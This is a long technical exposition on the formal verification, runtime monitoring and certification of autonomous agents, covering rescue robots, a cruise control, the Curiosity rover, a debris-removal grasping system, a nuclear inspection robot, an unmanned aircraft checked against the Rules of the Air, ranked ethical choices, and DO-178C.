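The robot never goes back to (0,0), because it only visits squares it has not yet marked. The human is still in the rubble, even though the robot's sensors and motors worked perfectly and everything AJPF verified about its beliefs is still true.

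### Three ways to model the world

The rescue robot was verified with the most conservative kind of environment model, in which the agent may receive any percept whenever it checks its sensors. The guarantees hold even if the sensors are faulty, but the search is large and can report violations that would not occur in practice.

The second option is to write a model by hand that leaves out combinations of inputs the engineers consider impossible. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cruise-control agent that has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The model assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions reduce the number of possible combinations from 16 to 10.

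| Assumptions | Possible combinations of percepts | Possible histories of five readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| Never both pedals | 12 | 248,832 |
| Never both pedals, and accelerates only when safe | 10 | 100,000 |

A checker does not follow each history separately, so the real saving differs from the one in the last column. The danger is that an assumption may be false. If the software crashes when a driver presses both pedals, a checker using this model will report no error because it never tests that input.

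The third option is to keep the random percepts and state each assumption as a logical formula, as in the proof about the stationary human. Engineers can then add or drop an assumption without searching the agent program again. For example, AJPF could not prove with random percepts alone that the rubble-lifting robot eventually believes the human is free. Dennis and colleagues derived this by assuming that whenever the robot intends to free the human, its sensors eventually report that the rubble is clear. However, assumptions added after the search do not make it smaller.

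### One description for the checker and the monitor

Ferrando and colleagues wanted the smaller search that a hand-written model allows, without having to trust the model blindly. They write the assumptions once and use them to generate both the environment model that AJPF uses before deployment and a runtime monitor that checks whether the real environment meets the same assumptions.

The common description is a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events that may occur. The events here are the arrival of a belief, the removal of a belief and the performance of an action. Trace expressions are hard for non-specialists to write, so Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a simpler language that is compiled into them. It has three kinds of constraint:

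- *When* constraints say that one belief can be present only while another is present, or only while it is absent.
- *Before* constraints say that one event must happen before another.
- *Cause* constraints say that an action produces or removes a belief.

The assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe takes one line:

`when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`

Leaving out repeated reports that change nothing, the compiler turns this into three linked expressions:

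```
W1 = +safe : W2
W2 = (+driver_accelerates : W3) ∨ (-safe : W1)
W3 = -driver_accelerates : W2
```

The colon means "and then continue as", and ∨ means "or". The monitor starts in W1, where it accepts only one event, the arrival of the belief `safe`. If the driver accelerates at that point, no expression matches and the monitor reports a violation.

The assumption is stronger than it sounds. In W3, the driver is accelerating, and the only event allowed is that the driver stops. If the car ahead brakes suddenly and the road becomes unsafe, the monitor will report a violation even though it was safe when the driver started accelerating.

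A program builds the environment model by listing every set of percepts that satisfies the *when* constraints and writing Java code that picks one at random. AJPF tries each possible pick in turn. The code also records which events have occurred, for the *before* constraints, and the agent's last action, for the *cause* constraints.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on the cruise control and on a simulation of the Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. The rover has eight percepts, which allow 256 combinations. Neither its mast nor its arm can be both open and closed, which leaves 144. After a command to open the mast, a *cause* constraint requires the belief that it is open, which reduces the number to 48.

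| Example | Checking with no constraints | Checking with constraints | Average monitor time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 0.5 ms |
| Curiosity simulation | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | 0.68 ms |

The monitor used almost no extra memory, and its time per event did not grow over runs of up to about 500 events. These measurements come from a PC, though, and a rover's computer would be slower.

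Some of the saving for the cruise control comes from a doubtful assumption. The 2021 version dropped the rule about pressing both pedals and added a *before* constraint, under which the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. But a cruise control can also reach the limit by accelerating on its own, so the model excludes some ordinary driving. The monitor would report a violation the first time this happened.

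### A proof that the simulator refuted

In one experiment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control so that it never overrides the driver. They checked whether, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The property fails with random percepts, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It holds under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

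In the simulator, accelerating when it was unsafe could crash the car, so the first result was a real problem, though an engineer might have dismissed it as a false alarm. The monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated, and from then on the proof did not cover the car's situation.

The two generated programs must also agree with each other, and Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the environment model matches its trace expression. As printed, the 2018 rule for generating percepts requires the driver to be pressing exactly one pedal, while the trace expression also allows neither. This may be only a misprint, and the 2021 paper uses a different rule. But if the code had followed the printed rule, the checker would have skipped every situation in which the driver pressed neither pedal, and the monitor would not have detected the omission.

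Monitors can also check some requirements that are difficult for a model checker. For example, a rover might have to drop off exactly as many soil samples as it collected, however many that is. A trace expression can describe this requirement, but ordinary temporal logic cannot, and a model checker would have to over-approximate it. The simpler constraint language does not support such requirements yet.

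### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor cannot predict a violation. In the Curiosity simulation, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open when the agent commanded it to. The monitor was set to receive the belief that the mast was open next, but a missing belief produces no event, so the monitor reported the problem only when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels. It would have reported nothing if the agent had waited.

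A monitor can detect that an assumption has been violated, but it cannot determine a safe response. During testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the check. In operation, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or to a fail-safe system, which someone has to design separately. The monitor also does not distinguish dangerous violations from harmless ones. For example, a driver who presses both pedals may violate an assumption without causing harm.

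This kind of monitor cannot check some assumptions, because it receives only the agent's percepts and actions. If the human crawls into a square that the rescue robot has already checked, the robot's percepts don't change, so the monitor cannot detect the movement without another source of information, such as a camera overlooking the site. Similarly, if a faulty radar always reports a clear road, the monitor will accept its reports as long as they arrive in an allowed order.

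### Catching a spent rocket stage

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over channels called topics. The tool ROSMonitoring monitors those messages. Farrell and colleagues describe its use in a simulated warehouse built for an industrial robotics competition, where it checked that a robot hanging from the ceiling kept its distance from a human worker.

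*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a system for removing debris from orbit. A spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper has to find a good place to grip a spent rocket stage, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision. The developers had already written the software, without verification in mind.

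The researchers wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. The requirements covered, for example, whether the camera produced a valid three-dimensional image, whether the gripper touched the right place and how much force it applied. The researchers verified some software components with Dafny and monitored the running system with ROSMonitoring.

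The researchers then deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. This is good evidence that the monitors work, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a monitor can only detect violations of requirements that someone has written. Experiments on a physical testbed showed that some requirements the system appeared to meet in simulation conflicted with the limitations of real hardware. No proof about the software could have revealed this, because the mistaken assumptions were about the equipment.

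### A verified agent as a safety function

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) decide in advance how a robot will respond to danger. Their robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary ROS software estimates its position and plans its route using methods that sometimes produce unsafe movements. A separate BDI agent watches for obstacles and can stop the robot, much as a "shield" can override a learned policy. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries call such a component a safety instrumented function.

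The requirement is that when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. A small Java program reads the laser scanner and gives the agent the percept `too_close` if the shortest distance is under 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan:

`+too_close : { True } ← stop_moving, +stopped`

The action `stop_moving` sends a message to another program, which sits between the route planner and the wheels and replaces the planner's speed commands with zero.

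Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

This property is much weaker than the requirement. AJPF cannot measure time, so "immediately" became "eventually". Even a short delay matters, because a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The plan also adds the belief `stopped` itself, so if a programmer deleted `stop_moving` from the plan, the agent would still satisfy the property while the robot drove into the wall.

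The check may have covered even less than that. The printed code for the verification environment supplies the percept `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. Unless some other part of the environment supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property holds trivially.

A Dafny proof shows that the program controlling the wheels sends zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes on the planner's commands unchanged. The proof applies to a model of the program, not to the Python code itself. The two may differ, because the paper describes the Python program as resuming normal driving when stop signals cease, whereas the model resumes only after a message that explicitly cancels the stop.

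The tests give more direct evidence that the robot stops. In a simulated waste store, the robot often came too close to walls and other objects, and the agent stopped it. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the route planner to avoid this, but the agent still had to intervene several times. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the path of the moving robot, and it stopped every time.

The safety function is not yet fully independent because it shares a laser scanner and a computer with the software it oversees, so a single fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate them in a final version. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, for instance if the robot stops near a hazard. A complete safety case would have to define which states are safe and how the robot recovers from a stop.

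### Contracts between components

A robot's nodes are also part of one another's environment. A route planner, for example, relies on another node to tell it where the robot is. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, write these dependencies as contracts. A contract states what a node assumes about its input, $A(i)$, and what it guarantees about its output, $G(o)$. If the input satisfies the assumption, the node will eventually produce an output that satisfies the guarantee:

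$$A(i) \Rightarrow \Diamond G(o)$$

Suppose that node 1 sends its output to node 2, so that $o_1 = i_2$. If node 1's guarantee implies node 2's assumption, $G_1(o_1) \Rightarrow A_2(i_2)$, the two contracts combine into one:

$$A_1(i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond G_2(o_2)$$

Other rules cover a node that sends its output to several others and a node that receives input from several.

For the two rescue robots, for example, Dennis and colleagues verified separately that the searching robot sends a message if it believes it has found a human, and that the lifting robot eventually believes the human is free if it receives such a message. To combine these results, they had to assume that every message arrives. The condition $o_1 = i_2$ in the rule above plays the same role, so anyone who applies the rule to robots that communicate by radio also has to justify that condition.

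With contracts, engineers can verify each node by whatever method suits it, such as proof for a planner and testing for a learned image classifier. The VANDA tool translates the contracts' guarantees into monitors for ROSMonitoring. It leaves out the assumptions to keep the monitors faster, since most assumptions follow from other nodes' guarantees.

That reasoning does not extend to assumptions about the outside world, since no node guarantees them. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions need separate treatment and suggest that monitoring them directly could help engineers diagnose failures. If a node breaks its guarantee, engineers without such monitors may not be able to tell whether the node is faulty or received an outside input that its contract did not cover.

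The results also depend on which nodes the engineers include. Real ROS systems can have very many nodes, so Luckcuck and colleagues recommend simplifying the system by hand first. They say engineers may leave out nodes from libraries that have proved reliable in most cases, such as `move_base`, a widely used route planner. Benjumea and colleagues used the same planner in the robot that kept coming too close to the walls.

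## An unmanned aircraft checked against the Rules of the Air

In most of the cases so far, the researchers chose which properties to check, but aviation already has a public standard for how pilots should behave. The UK version, the Rules of the Air, is about 15,000 words long. Regulators assume a qualified crew will be flying, but if software takes over the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to provide evidence about the software.

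In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues investigated whether model checking could supply some of this evidence. They wrote a Gwendolen agent called the Executive, which flies a simulated aircraft, and checked it with AJPF, the tool used for the rescue robot. The model checker itself would need formal approval before a regulator could rely on it.

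### The Executive

The Executive divides a flight into eleven phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding before the runway, lining up, being ready for take-off, taking off, cruising, emergency avoidance, approach, landing, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. It decides when to change phase, while a separate flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces.

The Executive gets information from seven subsystems, which cover air traffic control, nearby aircraft, weather and airspace closures, fuel, position, routes, and the condition of the vehicle. It polls each one in turn, which prevents messages from overwhelming the agent and reduces the number of states that AJPF has to search.

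Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air, and fourteen come from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does without a written rule. The other two are a second version of a separation rule and a requirement that the agent discard old fuel readings.

Half of the fourteen airmanship properties require only that the Executive keep polling a particular subsystem. For example, the requirement that a commander pay attention to air traffic control becomes □◇B polled(atc), which means "the agent believes infinitely often that it has polled air traffic control". An agent that asked for instructions and ignored them would satisfy this property. A few other properties cover the agent's response, such as one requiring it to divert when it learns that airspace has closed.

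### Turning rules into formulas

The table shows three of the translations, slightly simplified.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | □(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid) |
| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) |
| An aircraft must not fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure | □((B alert500 ∧ B airborne) → ◇B emergency_avoid) |

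The taxi rule loses the least meaning when written as a formula, because both versions forbid taxiing unless a condition is met. Webster and colleagues added similar formulas for lining up and taking off. They still had to assume that the flight control system carries out the Executive's instructions, so that an instruction to taxi does not result in a take-off.

The formula for the head-on rule leaves out more, because it does not mention turning right. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), an earlier study of three rules, included the turn in its formula, □(B object_approaching → B direction(right)). In the 2014 design, the Executive only switches to the emergency-avoidance phase, and the route planner works out the turn. If the planner always steered left, the aircraft would break the rule even though the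 Executive satisfied its formula. The planner therefore needs separate verification, which is harder still if it is a trained neural network. The formula also sets no deadline, so the Executive could change phase too late to avoid a collision.

Two more rules have the same formula. One requires a commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when flying with clearance. The other forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to risk a collision. Webster and colleagues argue that the formula captures "all possible measures" because changing phase is the only thing the Executive can do about an intruder. But this makes the meaning of the rule depend on the design, since it is easier to show that an agent has tried all its options when it has fewer of them.

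In the 500-foot formula, *airborne* means that the aircraft is not waiting, taxiing before or after the flight, taking off or landing. The formula relies on the sensor to raise an alert at the right distance. It also omits the rule's exception for aircraft with written permission from the regulator. The rule appears in a passage about flying low, but Webster and colleagues extended it to cover other aircraft in flight.

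The approach to the destination is not on the list of exclusions, so the formula should apply there. But the Executive polls the sensor for nearby aircraft only while it is cruising or avoiding a collision. During an approach it would receive no new alerts, so the formula would hold trivially however close another aircraft came.

A translation can also be stricter than the original. One rule forbids an aircraft from setting off for certain airports in poor weather if it cannot contact them by radio. Under the formula, if these conditions ever hold while the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, it must stay there forever, even if the weather clears.

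Rules can also conflict. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, but it must turn right to avoid a head-on collision. In one 2011 version of the formulas, Webster and colleagues made an exception to the left-turn rule when an object is approaching, so that avoiding a collision takes priority. They also planted an error that made the agent turn right to avoid an object and then left to navigate, and AJPF found it. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes looking for such conflicts in the UK's rules for drivers by running formal versions of several rules side by side.

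Nobody has translated all the Rules of the Air, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes doing so as impractical, partly because some passages can be read in several ways. Liu's 2012 master's thesis at the University of Liverpool translated sixty of the rules into temporal logic but did not verify an aircraft against them. Some phrases have no obvious translation. For example, an aircraft that has landed must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so", but the temporal operator ◇ ("eventually") allows any delay.

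### Measuring 500 feet

The first environment model contained alerts but no distances. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012), therefore built a second one that tracks the heading, speed, latitude and longitude of two aircraft. It gives the agent the belief `separation_unsafe` exactly when they are less than 500 feet apart. The property to check is then

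□¬B separation_unsafe

In this model the belief is always accurate, so the result concerns the distance itself, as calculated by the model.

A single intruder flies straight towards the aircraft at the same altitude and never changes course. When the sensor detects it, the Executive switches to emergency avoidance and the aircraft turns right by about 11 degrees. The aircraft turns back towards its route once the intruder is out of range. Webster and colleagues kept only the plans that the Executive needs for this manoeuvre.

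With everything fixed, the model has only one possible run, so checking it is close to running a single test. Webster and colleagues reply that the checker examines every state in that run and returns a trace if it finds a violation. To cover more cases, they had the checker vary the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps. The property held for all 1,001 values. They do not report how many states the search visited or how long it took.

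The intruder's speed, heading and starting point never varied. The checker could vary these as well, but each would add to the search.

Adding physics to the model can also reduce how much of the agent gets checked. If no aircraft comes close in a physical model, the agent never receives the alert and never runs its avoidance plans. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

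They then compared the physical model with a detailed flight simulator.

| Model | Sensor range | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 16,700 feet | 944 feet |
| Physical model | 20,000 feet | 1,129 feet |
| Physical model with gradual turns | 20,000 feet | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 20,000 feet | 820 feet |

The original model overestimated the separation by 309 feet, a dangerous error because the aircraft were closer together than the model predicted. The model was therefore not an over-approximation of the simulator, so a proof about the model does not automatically hold for the simulator.

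The error arose partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the first turn took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the error to 109 feet. Webster and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining error comes from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn. They checked the revised model, and the property still held for every sensor range.

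They give no simulator result for the shortest range. Subtracting the original error of 309 feet from 944 feet leaves 635 feet, so the aircraft would probably still comply, but with a much smaller margin than in the first model.

### A fuel reading that was never deleted

Most of the properties held when Webster and colleagues first checked the Executive, but some did not. One that failed says that the agent eventually deletes every fuel reading:

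□(B fuel(level,L,N) → ◇¬B fuel(level,L,N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. If an old reading remains when a new one arrives, the agent has two beliefs about its fuel and may use the old one to approve a route.

AJPF found a violation after 28 states, in 5 minutes 41 seconds. A more detailed trace showed the aircraft back at the ramp after landing at Sumburgh, still holding a reading of 200 litres. The plans for approach and landing did delete the reading they had requested, although the trace had suggested a fault in them.

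The counterexample had shown that a fuel reading was left over but not why, so Webster and colleagues went through the rest of the code to find the cause. The Executive receives a fuel reading before its first taxi, before its approach, and before taxiing to the ramp. It deleted the second and third readings but not the first.

They fixed the error by adding one instruction, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, to the plan that asks for a flight route. AJPF then verified the property, visiting 365 states in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, or about 20 seconds per state. In the 2011 study, SPIN had checked a simpler model of an aircraft's decisions in milliseconds.

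Model checking found the error, which the simulated flights had missed because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. Simulation also exposed a flaw in the model, an unrealistic turn.

### When the safest act breaks a rule

A good pilot sometimes has to break the rule to turn right. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would steer towards it. In 2011, Webster and colleagues added plans for the agent to turn left in this situation. They replaced the formula about turning right with three formulas, for when the agent believes the other aircraft will turn right, when it believes the aircraft will turn left, and when it does not know the aircraft's intention, and the agent satisfied all three.

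This approach works only for exceptions that a programmer has foreseen. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen to handle other cases. Their agent first tries its ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or they have failed, it requests alternatives from a planner. The planner labels each alternative with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a numerical rank, which is higher for worse violations.

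The agent compares plans by the worst concern each might violate. If those concerns have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If that is also a tie, it compares violations at the next rank down. In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off.

| Option | Possible violations, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left off the runway | Damaging itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
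| Turn right off the runway | Damaging itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight ahead | Hitting a crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left.

Dennis and colleagues verified a different example, in which an intruder keeps approaching after the agent has turned right. The planner offers three alternatives:

- Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (4).
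- An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft (4) or objects on the ground (3), and breaks the 500-foot rule (2).

The agent turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. One of the four properties it verified was

□(B concern(hit_aircraft) → B others_violate([hit_aircraft]))

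This means that if the agent's chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every plan it has not yet tried. The other three properties each cover a less serious concern. If the chosen plan raises that concern, every untried plan raises it or a more serious one. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not fully prove that the agent makes the best choice. An agent that tried an emergency landing before returning to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the properties do not cover the landing's additional violations. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could close such gaps.

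Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster developed the method further in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a scenario from that study in which an aircraft must make an emergency landing. Harm to people is ranked worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. AJPF checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

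Choosing the least bad option does not guarantee a good outcome. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot programmed so that it may bump into people to stop them from falling into a hole. Dennis and colleagues verified that a person does not fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. They could not verify that nobody ever falls in, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person.

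### Checking the ranking

All these results take the ranking as given. The published code for the brake-failure example numbers the concerns in reverse, probably by mistake, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a crewed aircraft. If the agent applied the comparison described above to those numbers, it would drive into the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it always picks the best plan according to its ranking would still succeed.

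The proofs also depend on the planner's labels. In the 2013 prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. The labels record only that a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or how serious the violation would be. A plan with a tiny chance of hitting a person therefore ranks below one that is certain to destroy a building. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to make such choices when outcomes are uncertain.

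Dennis and Fisher accept that the ranking needs its own justification. They describe a related study in which they verified that a robot followed a ranking of its options based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They did not establish whether that ranking matched the values of the people affected.

Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough to ask those people to approve the ranking. Their example is a smart home that can switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. They also programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

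When a fire broke out at night, the house would not evacuate people. They needed the lights to see their way out, so the −1 was a means to the +10, and the principle ruled out the evacuation even though the total was positive. Each value looks reasonable, so someone asked to approve them could easily miss this consequence.

Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios where people agree on the right answer, such as requiring the house to evacuate its occupants in every fire, by day or night. The emergency-landing check is one example. Such checks can expose a bad ranking, but only in situations someone thought to include, and they do not determine how to fix it. The smart home's designers could not agree on a solution when they first published the system. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on, which makes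 it a side effect of the evacuation and no longer a means to it.

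## DO-178C and other standards for systems that decide for themselves

If a manufacturer submitted the proofs about the Executive, the agent that flew the simulated aircraft, a regulator would have to fit them into existing rules for aircraft software. The main standard for civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA issued in 2011. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes compliance with it as the primary way to get such software approved. EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent, ED-12C, and its training course on the standard, *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, was still open for enrolment in October 2026.

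### Assurance levels and traceability

Under DO-178C, the amount of work depends on how much harm a software failure could do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
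| E | None | 0 | No set amount of code |

An objective in DO-178C is something the developers must demonstrate, for example that the code complies with its detailed requirements. An agent in sole charge of an airliner would presumably be level A, because one bad decision could destroy the aircraft.

Many objectives concern traceability. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, refine them into low-level requirements that a programmer can implement directly, and then write the code. They record which items at each stage correspond to which items at the next. They must write code for any requirement that lacks it, and remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

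BDI plans suit traceability fairly well because each one is short and its purpose is easy to read. But traceability compares requirements with code, so it cannot reveal a situation missing from both. Until model checking exposed the gap, the satellite developers had no plan for a thruster that breaks again after being repaired.

### Four tests for A and (B or C)

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Level A requires the strictest version, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a complete yes/no expression in the code, and its conditions are the parts that are true or false. Testers have to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

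For example, suppose that software allows reverse thrust if the pilot has selected it (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, which shows that each condition affects it. Level B requires only that the decision be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. Those two tests would miss the error if a programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B", but test 4 would reveal it.

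For $n$ independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least $n+1$ tests, compared with $2^n$ for every combination, but the smaller set can miss faults. If the programmer had mistakenly written "A and exactly one of B and C", the code would pass all four tests, and the tests would achieve full MC/DC on it. But the code would block reverse thrust whenever the aircraft had weight on both sets of wheels, as it does after any normal landing. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that case anyway, but MC/DC coverage would be complete with or without it.

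Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is practical for a BDI program, but it is a weak check. The guard of a plan is a decision, so a guard with three conditions needs about four tests, and the total number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program. The number of paths grows far faster. In Winikoff and Cranefield's example, a few hundred tests could exercise every guard of the 42 plans while following almost none of the six trillion successful paths.

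Engineers would also have to decide whether plans count as code. An interpreter treats plans as data, so a few simple test plans might execute every line of the interpreter without running any of the plans that control the aircraft.

### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal analysis in place of many reviews and tests, for instance to show that requirements are consistent or that code meets its low-level requirements. If they replace tests of the code with proof, they have no test runs from which to measure coverage. They must instead show that they have fully verified each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous code.

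The supplement also sets conditions on the proof. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Developers must justify every assumption, and if they rely on a tool to skip other checks, they may have to qualify the tool. They must show that any property they prove about source code also holds for the compiled program. They still have to test the software on the computer that will fly, since a proof about a program does not cover the hardware.

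The Executive's proofs would need much more work to meet these conditions. AJPF ran the agent on a special Java virtual machine, which an aircraft would not use. Developers would also have to show that no requirement depends on the short-lived beliefs that AJPF can miss. Nobody has argued that the study's 23 properties form a complete set of requirements.

### Complete requirements, repeatable behaviour and a licensed pilot

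Fisher and colleagues point out that certification often assumes that hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's lifetime. These assumptions are harder to justify for a robot that works among people, and harder still if a component keeps learning in use, because its own behaviour may change.

For a decision layer, engineers can recover part of this by listing every kind of belief the agent might receive, as in the satellite study. Requirements that cover the whole list may still be incomplete with respect to the world, because two situations that need different responses can produce the same beliefs.

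People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that prevents conflicts by grounding every aircraft. To rule this out, a regulator would have to specify how much traffic the system must handle.

The objection that autonomous behaviour is not repeatable is weaker, because a BDI program can be entirely deterministic. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, associate autonomy with nondeterminism, meaning that the inputs do not determine exactly what the system will do. But a BDI program that always takes the first plan whose guard matches will produce the same actions when it receives the same percepts in the same order. The random choices in AJPF's checks come from the environment model.

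Engineers can verify that a program is deterministic. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) did so for the safety controller of a nuclear inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, using a model with 209 states. A neural network that has stopped learning will also usually give the same output for the same input. A system stops being repeatable when its threads run in a different order, as happened on the Remote Agent, or when it keeps learning. It is harder to predict how a system will respond to an input that nobody has tried, and this can be a problem even when the system is deterministic.

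Certifying judgement is a more serious problem. The US Navy certifies an aircraft as safe for flight if a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission in it. Pilots qualify through a separate process, which ends when a commanding officer decides to trust their judgement in unexpected situations. If software replaces the pilot, neither process covers the software's decisions.

Fisher and colleagues suggest using the licensing of humans to find the missing requirements. Regulators would look at what licensing tests cover, what examiners assume, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what controls and displays the person uses. Examiners assume many things without testing them, such as that pilots know passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and that pilots want to avoid crashing.

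Some tests designed for people would have to change for software. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and have to reason about the subject, but software could store all the answers without being able to apply them. Other tests would become unnecessary, such as those that check whether a candidate is too impulsive or too proud to take criticism.

### Reactions, rules and principles

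Fisher and colleagues also propose a framework that separates three layers of behaviour, so that regulators can assess each one differently.

| Layer | What it covers | Example from aviation | Example from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level feedback control | Autopilot | The flight control system under the Executive |
| Rules | Required behaviour in normal situations | Rules of the Air | The Executive's plans |
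| Principles | Priorities for situations the rules do not cover well | Airmanship | The agent that ranks its options by the harm they might do |

The framework separates following rules from deciding when to break them. For instance, a car might have to drive on the wrong side of the road to get around an obstacle. If the program represents its reasons explicitly, an assessor can distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds to avoid a crash. Local law determines whether the second car is justified. Fisher and colleagues note that German law did not allow speeding even to save a life.

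The difficult part is deciding when an agent should switch from its ordinary plans to principles. The agent in the ethical-choice prototype by Dennis and colleagues looked for alternatives only after its ordinary plans had run out. It would therefore follow a plan that applied but was dangerous, such as turning right towards an aircraft that is about to turn left. Fisher and colleagues ask how a system should recognise such situations, but the framework provides no way to do so.

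Someone must also translate the rules into logic. Fisher and colleagues consider it hopeless to expect existing tools to turn whole standards into clean formal specifications. An alternative is to infer a model from logs of a system's past behavior, but the resulting certificate would cover only the kinds of run in those logs.

### A checklist for choosing where to land

Costello and Xu tried to write requirements for judging where to land a large helicopter on unprepared ground. US Navy and Marine Corps pilots use a checklist called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). Their training for it takes 17 sessions and 36 flight hours.

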